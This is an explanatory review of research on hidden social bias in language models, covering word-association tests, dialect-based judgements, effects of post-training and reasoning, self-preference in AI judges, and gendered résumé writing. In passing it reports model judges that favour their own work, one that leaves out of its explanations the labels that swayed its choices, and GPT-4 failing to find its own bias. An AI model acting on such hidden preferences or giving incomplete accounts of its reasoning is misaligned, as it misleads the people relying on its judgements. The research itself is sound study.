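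In 2017 the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used embeddings to build a counterpart of the IAT. As Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, explain, it replaces the speed of a person's response with the similarity between words. For a single name, the calculation is:

association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

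Suppose one name has an average similarity of 0.30 to pleasant words and 0.20 to unpleasant ones, and another has 0.22 and 0.24. Subtracting the second number from the first gives associations of 0.10 and −0.02, so the first name is more closely associated with pleasant words in the text. Caliskan and colleagues found that associations in ordinary text resembled those people show on the IAT.

A word can acquire such an association without anyone writing anything prejudiced. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gives the examples of "cause", which often appears near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore", which appears near "peace" and "health". People rate both words as neutral but still show the difference on indirect tests. A group that newspapers mention mainly in crime reports could acquire a bad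 association in the same way, even if every report were accurate.

Some psychologists now explain human implicit bias this way too, as a result of repeatedly seeing certain things together rather than of hidden hostility. If they are right, people and models may acquire some associations in similar ways, though the associations may still affect their decisions differently.

### Why post-training may leave them in place

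People who rate a model's answers can mark one down for saying that women are bad at managing people. But they have little reason to object when the model suggests that Ben run a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings, because someone has to run each workshop. As with human reviewers, the bias becomes visible only across many decisions.

Developers would not want to remove every association with a group. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, suggests that a model should probably still associate yoga more with women, if more women do it, and should know that men have historically worked outside the home more often in many countries. In her account, post-training mainly changes how a model responds to prompts like those in the data it uses, so a prompt that is different enough can still bring out the older pattern.

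In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 before and after post-training. They asked each version how much it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits, and had it pair "black" and "white" with words on those themes. Post-training cut agreement with the statements from 50% to 8%, but the share of pairings that fitted the stereotype rose from 64% to 91%. A model with no preference would pair the words that way 50% of the time.

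The rise may have little to do with race. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the later version made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, a tilt against the stereotype. When they made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, the figure was 94%, almost the same as in the original test. Measurements inside a smaller version of the model also suggested that it processed the ambiguous words as colours after post-training.

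Sun and colleagues conclude that the model did not register race, so its training against racism had no effect. Many of the pairings may instead have reflected the English use of "black" for gloom and menace, rather than people. When the researchers replaced the smaller model's internal numbers for the two words with numbers from a prompt about race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97% to 71%. Both explanations would predict a fall, but 71% is still well above an even split.

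### Pairing names with words

The best-known test of this kind comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave existing bias tests to GPT-4, one of the best-performing models at the time, and found little bias. For example, when a question about people from different groups didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

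Their own test gives a model two names and a list of words, and asks it to write one of the names after each word. A gender version might use Julia and Ben, with words such as "wedding", "parents", "salary" and "office" in random order. The score is:

score = share of Julia's words that are about home + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities subjects. That reply scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

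Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family with 33,600 prompts, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of the 21. Bias scores were highest for race, especially when the prompts used the words "black" and "white", which matters because these words also name colours. The models also associated negative words with African and Arab names, but less strongly. They showed no such bias against Asian and Hispanic names, and they favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

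To see whether models also made biased decisions, the researchers wrote a decision task for each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models declined to decide in about a fifth of cases. The published statistics imply that about 61% of the remaining decisions went against the disadvantaged group, compared with the 50% expected without bias.

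In a hiring version, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate and tended to recommend the white one for an executive job and the Black one for a secretarial job. Because the model made up the profiles, the candidates may not have been equally qualified, unlike the matched applicants in a correspondence experiment. The bias could have entered when GPT-4 described the candidates, when it chose between them, or at both points.

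Bai and colleagues then examined whether GPT-4's pairings predicted its decisions. The odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 2.68 times as high for each one-point increase in the association score. One point is a large difference, from balanced pairings to completely stereotyped ones. If the chance of such a decision were 50% with balanced pairings, it would be 73% with completely stereotyped ones.

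However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, one after the other. A model's output depends on everything already in the conversation, including its own answers, so GPT-4 may have chosen Ben for the management workshop partly because it had just written "management – Ben". The result shows that pairings and decisions are correlated within a conversation, but it is weaker evidence that a score from a separate test would predict the model's later decisions.

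### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for bias without naming any group. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and translations of the same tweets into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. Repeating the test with unmatched tweets gave similar results.

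Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. They also asked the models about African Americans directly. The table gives the adjectives that the two most recent models associated most strongly with each, as listed in the preprint.

| Model | African Americans, named directly | Speakers of African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
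| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models associated its speakers less with jobs that usually require a degree, such as professor or economist, and more with jobs such as cook or guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

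Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general tendency to mark down dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the results.

They describe the models' associations as more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. In those experiments, which go back to 1933, people picked adjectives for a group that the researchers named. The models had a different task, judging speakers from a tweet, and people today might also judge the writers of some of these tweets harshly. The gap between the two columns of the table is stronger evidence, because both columns describe the same models.

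Post-training seems to have widened that gap. GPT-3.5 was trained on people's ratings of its answers, unlike its predecessor GPT-3. Its adjectives for African Americans were much more favourable than GPT-3's, but those for speakers of the dialect barely changed, moving from −1.15 to −1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers know about open racism and train against it, but common training sets include no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

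### Newer models

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, a process developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones gave Bai's word-pairing test to models from 2024 and 2025, with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
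| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For Claude, about 80% of pairings fitted the stereotype without reasoning and 59% with it. The OpenAI comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in other ways.

Reasoning made no significant difference when Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words such as "cause" and "restore", so it did not weaken associations in general. They suggest that reasoning gives a model's training against prejudice more chance to affect the answer, much as Roessel and colleagues think people correct a negative first reaction to an accent when they have time. This would also explain why the effect differs between companies, which train their models differently. But a lower score could also mean that a model does better on this test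 and remains biased elsewhere.

Another test, *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), compares questions that name a group with questions that only hint at it through characteristics linked to the group. When the questions didn't contain enough information for an answer, all eight models with publicly available weights gave more stereotyped answers to questions with hints than to questions that named the group. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest bias score, so size did not prevent the bias. Three closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had nearly identical scores for both kinds of question. When the questions did contain the answer, those three showed almost no bias with hints either.

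The gap between results on direct and indirect tests is therefore still common, but it has largely disappeared in some models, at least on certain tests. GPT-4's results from 2024 no longer reliably predict what a current model will do.

### Is "implicit" only an analogy?

The IAT measures how fast people respond, while Bai's test records which words a model writes. If a person were asked to write Julia or Ben next to "wedding", psychologists would probably consider the answer more explicit than implicit, since people choose what they write. Bai and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to compare their scores with IAT scores. They use "implicit" to mean that associations are measured indirectly, and say the term implies nothing about what is conscious or unconscious in models or people.

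Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, tried to make human and model biases comparable by applying the same measure to both. They built networks from the word associations of people and models, and found that the biases were alike in some respects and different in others.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) that models wrote while sorting words, as a counterpart to response time in people. They report that four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote more tokens when the task went against a stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a reversed or inconsistent pattern, probably because its safety training made it flag or reject sensitive associations.

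Reasoning token counts are only partly comparable to response times on the IAT, where delays last a fraction of a second. The tokens are the model's written-out working, and a model may produce more of them simply because it comments on an unusual instruction.

A more basic objection is that a model has no private belief to conceal. In *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) note that the distinction between explicit and implicit bias matters in people partly because they have less control over automatic associations than over what they say. It is unclear whether a similar difference in control exists in models. A model may answer a direct question well and do badly on a word-pairing task only because developers trained it on direct questions. Morehouse and colleagues think it is more useful to call the tests direct and indirect.

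Their terms describe the tests more accurately, but in practice a model can still resemble a person who doesn't notice their own bias. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to find any. An employer who relied on that check would have missed the pattern, whatever was happening inside the model.

### What a forced choice brings out

Bai's word-pairing prompt offers two names and no way to leave a word unassigned. To score zero for bias, a model would have to split the words evenly, although the instruction seems to be a request to find a connection. A person given the same prompt might also guess that they were supposed to sort the words by stereotype. Hullman finds the results unsurprising because there are so many possible prompts, and so little agreement on which ones should count, that researchers can easily find some that produce a large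 bias. She suggests asking how often people are likely to use a model for the task in question.

Bai and colleagues found less bias when they asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller gap than when it had to divide the subjects between a man and a woman.

But not all the evidence depends on dividing things between two groups. The models Hofmann tested judged each text separately, and the prompts didn't mention race. Some real tasks also force a choice, such as deciding which of two finalists should get a scholarship, and a forced-choice result may be a reasonable warning about those tasks even if it is a poor guide to others.

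### Do the tests predict ordinary use?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether short artificial tests, which they call "trick tests", identify the models that are least biased in realistic use. One trick test gives a model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" is. It compares how accurately the model answers when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she". To measure bias in realistic use, the researchers had models write descriptions of imaginary customers, exercises for people learning English, and bedtime stories about children who grow up to have various jobs. They counted how often the characters were male or female.

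One study used three measures of gender bias, each with one trick test and three writing tasks. Among three sizes of the model Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every trick test. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on writing tasks, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. Results were similar for four versions of a Google model. Results also differed between writing tasks, so a realistic test using bedtime stories would not have identified the least biased model for writing language exercises.

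These results make it hard to trust a single overall bias score for a model, but they cover only seven models and one kind of bias, so they don't prove that artificial tests never predict anything.

Morehouse and colleagues developed a framework called EcoLevels to help researchers choose a suitable test. It sorts tests into three levels: associations between words, decisions in an artificial task, and output that resembles what real users ask for. Tests at the first level can show which stereotypes a model has absorbed, but a researcher who wants to know whether it will disadvantage job applicants should use the third level and give the model the kind of documents an employer would.

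The conclusion can depend on the level tested. Morehouse and colleagues note that word-association tests find strong links between gender and occupation, while the realistic tests of job materials they reviewed found no significant gender bias. One explanation they offer is that developers paid special attention to job applications in post-training. If so, a model could keep the association and still score men's and women's résumés equally. A later section examines whether models do this. Bai and colleagues found a closer link between associations and decisions, but they had designed each decision to match its word test. In research on people, too, IAT scores predicted behaviour best when the test closely matched the behaviour.

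### A definition that needs no hidden belief

The term "implicit bias" can still be useful for models if it describes their behavior on a particular task. A model is implicitly biased on a task if a cue to someone's group changes its output, even though the model rejects such an effect when asked directly.

To test a model for implicit bias, researchers give it many pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue and compare the average results. They then ask the model whether the cue should make a difference. The test doesn't require measuring response times, assuming that the model has private beliefs, or making it choose between groups. A result for one task can't be assumed to hold for others. A difference in either direction counts, so a model that favoured a disadvantaged group while saying the cue should make no difference would also be implicitly biased.

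Few studies carry out both steps on a realistic task. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" (not transgender). This fits the definition, but only for a word-pairing task. Hofmann and colleagues tested models on tasks closer to real decisions, but their direct questions were about African Americans in general, not about whether a defendant's dialect should affect the verdict.

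Whether a model's bias counts as implicit can depend on how the model answers when asked about it directly. Suppose a scholarship panel has a model score the same essay in standard English and in African American English, and the second version gets a lower score. If the model answers that dialect should make no difference, it is implicitly biased on this task. If it answers that essays in standard English deserve higher scores, the bias is explicit, though the lower score may be just as unfair.

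## Do models favour some groups' voices when they write and judge text?

A scholarship panel could use a model to write sample essays and score real ones, and the model could be biased at either task. Kumar and colleagues tested models in both roles using creative writing, which lets a model choose whose experience to describe.

### Two scores for subtle bias

Kumar and colleagues combined 12 tasks, such as writing a haiku, a blog post or a dance script, with 30 themes, such as castles, friends and globalisation. This gave them 360 default prompts, such as "Write a haiku about stars". They then adapted each prompt for each of eight identities: white, Black and Asian; man, woman and non-binary; straight and queer. These versions told the model that it had an inherent understanding of being, for example, Black, and asked it not to make this the focus of the text. The researchers gave all 3,240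 prompts, including the 2,880 identity prompts, to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

The Representative Bias Score measures whether a model's default text is closer to its text for some identities than for others. A separate program turned each whole text into a single embedding, and the researchers calculated:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the default text and the identity text

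They averaged each identity's distances over all tasks. The score is the standard deviation of those averages within one category, such as gender. If the averages are 0.10 for "man", 0.20 for "woman" and 0.15 for "non-binary", the score is about 0.04. "Man" then counts as the most normal identity for the model because its texts are closest to the default.

For the Affinity Bias Score, a model reads the texts written for each identity in a category, with no labels attached, and picks the best one according to a list of criteria. The score is the standard deviation of the shares in which it picks each identity's text. If it picks the man's text 70% of the time, the woman's 20% and the non-binary person's 10%, the score is:

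√[((0.7 − 0.333)² + (0.2 − 0.333)² + (0.1 − 0.333)²) / 3] = 0.262

An even split would score 0, and a model that always picked the same one of three groups would score 0.47. With two groups, the score is how far each share is from one half, so 0.19 means a split of 69% to 31%.

### Results for three older models

The table gives the identity closest to each model's default writing, the identity whose texts each model picked most often, and the scores. Asterisks mark scores that Kumar and colleagues found statistically significant.

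| | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: race | White, 0.023 | Black, 0.041* | White, 0.014 |
| Writing: gender | Man, 0.026 | Man, 0.043* | Man, 0.036 |
| Writing: orientation | Straight, 0.049 | Straight, 0.055* | Straight, 0.038 |
| Judging: race | White, 0.203* | Black, 0.133* | Black, 0.082* |
| Judging: gender | Man, 0.171* | Woman, 0.061 | Non-binary, 0.059 |
| Judging: orientation | Straight, 0.190* | Queer, 0.155* | Straight, 0.002 |

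Kumar and colleagues conclude that models' writing leans markedly towards white, straight and male identities, but only LLaMA-2's writing scores were significant. On race, LLaMA-2's default texts were closest to those it wrote as a Black person. When judging text, GPT-4 favoured white, straight and male identities, while LLaMA-2 leaned away from them in all three categories. Mixtral showed little preference on sexual orientation.

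Preferences also varied by task. In very short stories, all three models often picked the Black version at least as much as the white one. Mixtral tended to favour the Asian version of a haiku, a Japanese form.

All three models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The measures remain relevant because researchers still use similar ones.

### Could position or chance explain the preferences?

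GPT-4 most often picked the identity that Kumar and colleagues list first in each category (white, man, straight), and LLaMA-2 most often picked the one they list second (Black, woman, queer). This could be a coincidence, but models that judge text often favour answers because of their position in the list. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites several studies in which reordering the answers changed a model's choice.

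Kumar and colleagues do not report shuffling the texts. In their sample prompt, the haiku that mentions Asia comes third, as in their list. If they always used that order, a model that tended to pick the first text would seem to prefer white, straight men. Position probably doesn't explain the whole result, since it would not make Mixtral favour the Asian version for haiku in particular. Still, the scores are hard to trust without a test that presents every set of texts in every order.

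Chance also raises the score, because even a judge with no preference will rarely split its choices exactly evenly. With three groups and N independent choices, each group's share has a variance of (1/3 × 2/3) / N around one third. The typical score from chance alone is therefore:

√(2 / 9N)

Chance would produce a score of about 0.025 over 360 choices and 0.067 over 50. GPT-4's scores for race and gender are far above both figures. The gender scores of about 0.06 for LLaMA-2 and Mixtral are more than twice what chance would produce over 360 choices, but would be close to chance over 50.

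The comparison with people used only 50 very short stories, judged by three graduates in language processing. Their choices on race resembled the models', but they tended to prefer the straight versions while the models preferred the queer ones. On gender, two of the three leaned towards the man's version and the models towards the non-binary one. With 50 choices, a judge with no preference would pick a particular group's stories between about 20% and 46% of the time in 19 out of 20 such tests, so only a strong preference would be distinguishable from chance.

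The three people also hardly agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.04 for race, −0.05 for gender and −0.01 for sexual orientation. Their choices therefore give no usable standard of which story was best, and without one, nobody can tell whether a model that preferred the queer versions was biased or had written better stories for that prompt.

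### A voice, a label or a caricature?

Some of the texts name the identity they were written for. One haiku ends in a "woman's heart", and another has "queer light dance" on mountain peaks. A model that picks such a poem may be reacting to the word rather than to a group's voice. Sometimes the word appears with a different meaning, as in the poem for the straight identity, where the peaks soar "straight to the sky". Other texts contain no visible trace of the identity.

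Labels can change a model's judgement. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of texts with made-up details about where each text came from, then swapped those details. In creative writing, swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 changed how often Claude 3 Haiku picked the first text by 71 percentage points, compared with 16 points for GPT-4o. Neither model mentioned the dates when explaining its choices, so an employer who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

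Hofmann's experiments with dialect showed that wording can matter even when a text doesn't name an identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of identity in a user's writing changed models' advice on medicine, law and pay. Models recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants, but higher ones for women than for men. To find out whether the Affinity Bias Score captures the effect of wording or of a named identity, researchers would have to calculate it separately for texts that name an identity and texts that don't.

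A different problem with the Representative Bias Score is that a large distance from the default could mean either that the default text reflects another group's experience or that the identity prompt produced a caricature. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), when models described themselves as non-binary people, they used more words that marked the group out, and their descriptions varied less. Descriptions of men were among the most varied and had few such words. If "man" changes a model's writing very little, the model may well be treating men as the normal case. But a small change doesn't show that the default text resembles what men write, because the score never compares a model's texts with anything a real person wrote.

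*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) studied five more recent models and supports part of the original finding. It used a similar distance measure and found that default responses were closest to those for people who were middle-aged, white, native-born and not disabled. The result for gender depended on which of two roles in a social scenario had the stated gender. In one role, "male" was closest to the default for two models and "female" for another two, while in the other role "male" was closest for all four models tested.

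Creative writing also differs from a scholarship file, which contains marks, references and a record of achievements that should limit how much a judge's taste matters. Reviewing research papers is a closer comparison. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers. Models could tell better papers from worse ones, but they rated the same paper higher when it carried the names of top male authors or elite institutions than when it was anonymous. The result for top male authors can't separate the effect of fame from that of gender. The paper also describes an experiment in which nine models showed a strong and consistent bias towards highly ranked institutions, but smaller gender effects that differed between models. A scholarship panel might therefore have more reason to worry about the name of an applicant's university than about the gender of their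 first name.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

People with affinity bias favour those who resemble them. The closest counterpart in language models is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text from itself or a similar model above equally good text from others. The Affinity Bias Score does not show whether a model favours what resembles it.

The simplest test asks a model to choose between its own answer and someone else's, without saying who wrote which. If it picks its own answer most of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They also replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a different model, and calculated:

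self-preference = chance of picking its own bad answer − chance of picking another model's bad answer

Suppose a judge picks its own bad answers 40% of the time and other models' bad answers 36% of the time. Most of its apparent self-preference then comes from difficulty telling good answers from bad ones, which leaves only four percentage points to explain.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this difficulty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. In one test, GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries 49% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries even more often. Other models still showed some bias. On a test of general knowledge, the largest Qwen2.5 model picked its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the comparison with other models' answers.

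Researchers have proposed two main causes for the self-preference that remains. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested instead that models prefer text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so both explanations would produce self-preference. If the second explanation is right, people who write like the model would benefit too.

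Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task that involved no writing style. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then scored the selections out of seven. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores, but most judges also gave high scores to those models' selections. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for this and for how strict each judge was, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

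The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges rated selections higher under their own label. For research proposals, the judge's own label also raised overall scores, by about 0.2 points out of ten, but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

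These results suggest that a model can favour work it takes to be its own. They don't rule out a preference for its own style, because the selections had no style. Labels also don't always lead a model to favour its own company's models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that in an earlier test Claude scored a human-written text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival company's model. Gemini scored a different text 0.28 points lower under a rival's label.

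### When applicants and employers use the same model

Employers don't normally tell a model who wrote an application, but self-preference could still affect hiring if the model favours its own style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before generative AI became common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had several models write a new one from the rest of the document. They then gave a model only the original summary and a new one, in random order, and had it choose the stronger one.

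The measure of bias was the difference between the chance that a model chose its own summary and the chance that it chose the other one. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points. After adjustment for features such as length, tone and how closely a summary matched the rest of the résumé, the gap for the five larger models was 67 to 82 points. A gap of 82 points means the model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

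The model-written summaries may still have been better in ways these adjustments missed. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while the models were asked to write roughly 32 to 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human summaries. The researchers also had people judge the quality of some of the summaries. Three models tended to pick their own version even when people had preferred the human one. This is stronger evidence of bias, though it comes from only three people per comparison, who each judged 30 pairs.

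It is less clear that the models favoured their own text in particular, rather than machine-written text in general. When choosing between its own summaries and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. In the comparisons that used human judgements of quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

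Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five candidates, one written by a human and one by the model, and the model chose four of the ten. The résumés it had written were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation may describe a market where some applicants use the employer's model and the rest use none. If nearly everyone uses a model, differences between models matter more.

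Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested that situation. They had 11 models write cover letters for ten jobs with 50 candidates each, and had nine of those models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, they largely agreed on which models wrote best. Letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average, and letters by the least favoured model scored 0.53 points below.

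Adding the candidate's CV reduced the advantage of the most favoured writer to 0.12 points. Self-preference was then largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and almost zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. By comparison, when judges saw only the CVs, they scored the stronger half of the candidates 2.25 points above the weaker half. The large gaps that Xu and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on showing the judge only two summaries. But Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so their results don't measure how much a CV would reduce a bias against human writing.

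Measurable features of the letters explained nearly all the differences between writers. Judges favoured letters whose content was close to the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, letters that were easy to read. Since these features left little for self-recognition to explain, the results fit a shared preference for such letters better than a preference by each judge for its own writing. A person who wrote in the same way would also benefit.

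Even a small bias could keep some applicants from getting an interview. In the worst case, the stronger candidates all used Llama-3.1-8B, a small free model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. The difference between the writing models pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Random variation and the overlap between the two groups displaced about two more, even when everyone used the same model. Every judge tended to mark down letters from the two free laptop models, so applicants who cannot pay for a better model could be at a disadvantage even though the judges are given no information about their income.

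## What do models write about job and scholarship applicants?

A model drafting an application selects which of the applicant's qualities to mention, much as a referee does in a recommendation letter. Researchers have compared letters about women and men for more than 20 years, and their results give a human baseline to compare with what models write.

### How referees describe women and men

In *Exploring the Color of Glass* (2003), Frances Trix and Carolyn Psenka examined 312 recommendation letters for people hired as faculty at a US medical school. Phrases that raised doubt, such as hedges and faint praise, appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of those for men. "Grindstone" words such as "hardworking" appeared in 34% and 23%, respectively. These words are compliments, but they can suggest that effort makes up for a lack of talent. Because the sample included only successful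 applicants, the study can't show whether the wording led to any rejections.

Juan Madera, Michelle Hebl and Randi Martin (2009) studied 624 letters recommending 194 applicants for psychology posts at one university. Referees used more communal words, such as "kind" and "helpful", for women and more agentic ones, such as "ambitious" and "assertive", for men. Professors then read letters without names or pronouns and rated applicants as less hireable when the letters were more communal. The researchers accounted for differences such as the number of publications. But referees may write about kindness when they have little else to praise, so the words may not have caused the lower ratings.

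Other studies support only some of these findings. Toni Schmader and colleagues (2007) found that 886 letters for chemists and biochemists were mostly similar for men and women, although men received more "standout" words such as "outstanding". Among 12,000 letters for economists, Markus Eberhardt and colleagues (2023) found more grindstone words for women and, in some cases, less praise for their ability. In Shawn Khan and colleagues' review of research on letters in medicine, seven of the 11 studies that compared adjectives found a gender difference. Six of those seven found more communal words for women, but only four found more agentic words for men. Referees therefore use more warm words for women fairly consistently, while differences in words about ambition, effort and excellence vary by field.

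There is less evidence that the wording of letters changes decisions. Only one of the 16 studies in the medical review examined whether wording was related to applicants' success. In economics, wording was related to the quality of candidates' first jobs, but this may be because referees know things about a candidate's work that researchers can't measure. An experiment by Madera and colleagues (2019) gives better evidence because it varied the phrases directly. Some doubt-raising phrases lowered professors' ratings of both men and women. If referees write such phrases more often about women, women will get lower ratings even if every reader treats men and women equally.

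Kuheli Dutt and colleagues (2016) examined 1,224 recommendation letters for postdoctoral fellowship applicants in the earth sciences. Women were about half as likely as men to get an excellent letter rather than a good one, though the analysis did not adjust for the quality of the applicants' research. The review by Ceci, Kahn and Williams covered more fields and found that letters for men and women were roughly equal, so the difference is probably small in general but larger in some fields.

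### The first tests of machine-written letters

Yixin Wan and colleagues (2023) ran the first such test of models, in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford University, write reference letters. In one experiment they supplied biographies and changed the names and pronouns, so that the same life story belonged to either a man or a woman. To find words that leaned towards one gender, they calculated:

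odds ratio = (uses of the word ÷ uses of all other words, in men's letters) / (the same fraction in women's letters)

If "leader" made up 20 of every 10,000 words in letters for men and 10 of every 10,000 in letters for women, its odds ratio would be about 2. Words such as "expert" and "integrity" were more common in letters for men, and "beauty" and "delight" in letters for women. Programs that rate a text's tone also rated ChatGPT's letters for men as more positive and more agentic.

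Both models sometimes added claims that the biography did not support, and the gender differences were more pronounced in those passages. When a model has no more facts about an applicant, it may add details that usually appear with men's or women's names in its training text.

When a model writes different letters for a man and a woman with the same biography, the difference is in one respect stronger evidence of bias than the research on human referees. The referees were describing different people, so a warmer letter for a woman might have been accurate.

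Wan and Kai-Wei Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral on reference letters, biographies and reviews of professors. The gap in agentic language between texts about men and texts about women tended to be larger when the models wrote them than when people did.

### Six newer models write and judge résumés

*Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, examined how language models write résumés and how they evaluate them. The researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, an average of 60 per occupation from each model. The models were GPT 5.4 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), Grok 4.1 (xAI), Llama 3.3 70B (Meta), Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the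 prompt, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) explains, and then had models score the résumés and suggest pay.

The differences in the writing resemble those in letters written by people. A Russian news report on the study, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), says that résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

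To test whether these differences remained, the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to predict from the remaining words which gender the model had been given. The classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since the two genders were equally common.

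A program can infer an applicant's gender from many weak clues, even if no single phrase gives it away. Suppose a résumé contains 19 independent clues, each of which points to the correct gender only 60% of the time. A program that went with the majority of the clues would be right about 81% of the time. A recruiter might notice none of them, and removing names from machine-written résumés would still leave a gendered pattern that another program could detect. A program's accuracy at guessing gender doesn't show whether the pattern harms anyone, which depends on how the reader responds to it.

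A gap in screening scores can come from the writing, the judging or both. The following invented scores show how researchers can separate them.

| Résumé written for | Label when judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A man | Man | 80 |
| A man | Woman | 79 |
| A woman | Woman | 78 |

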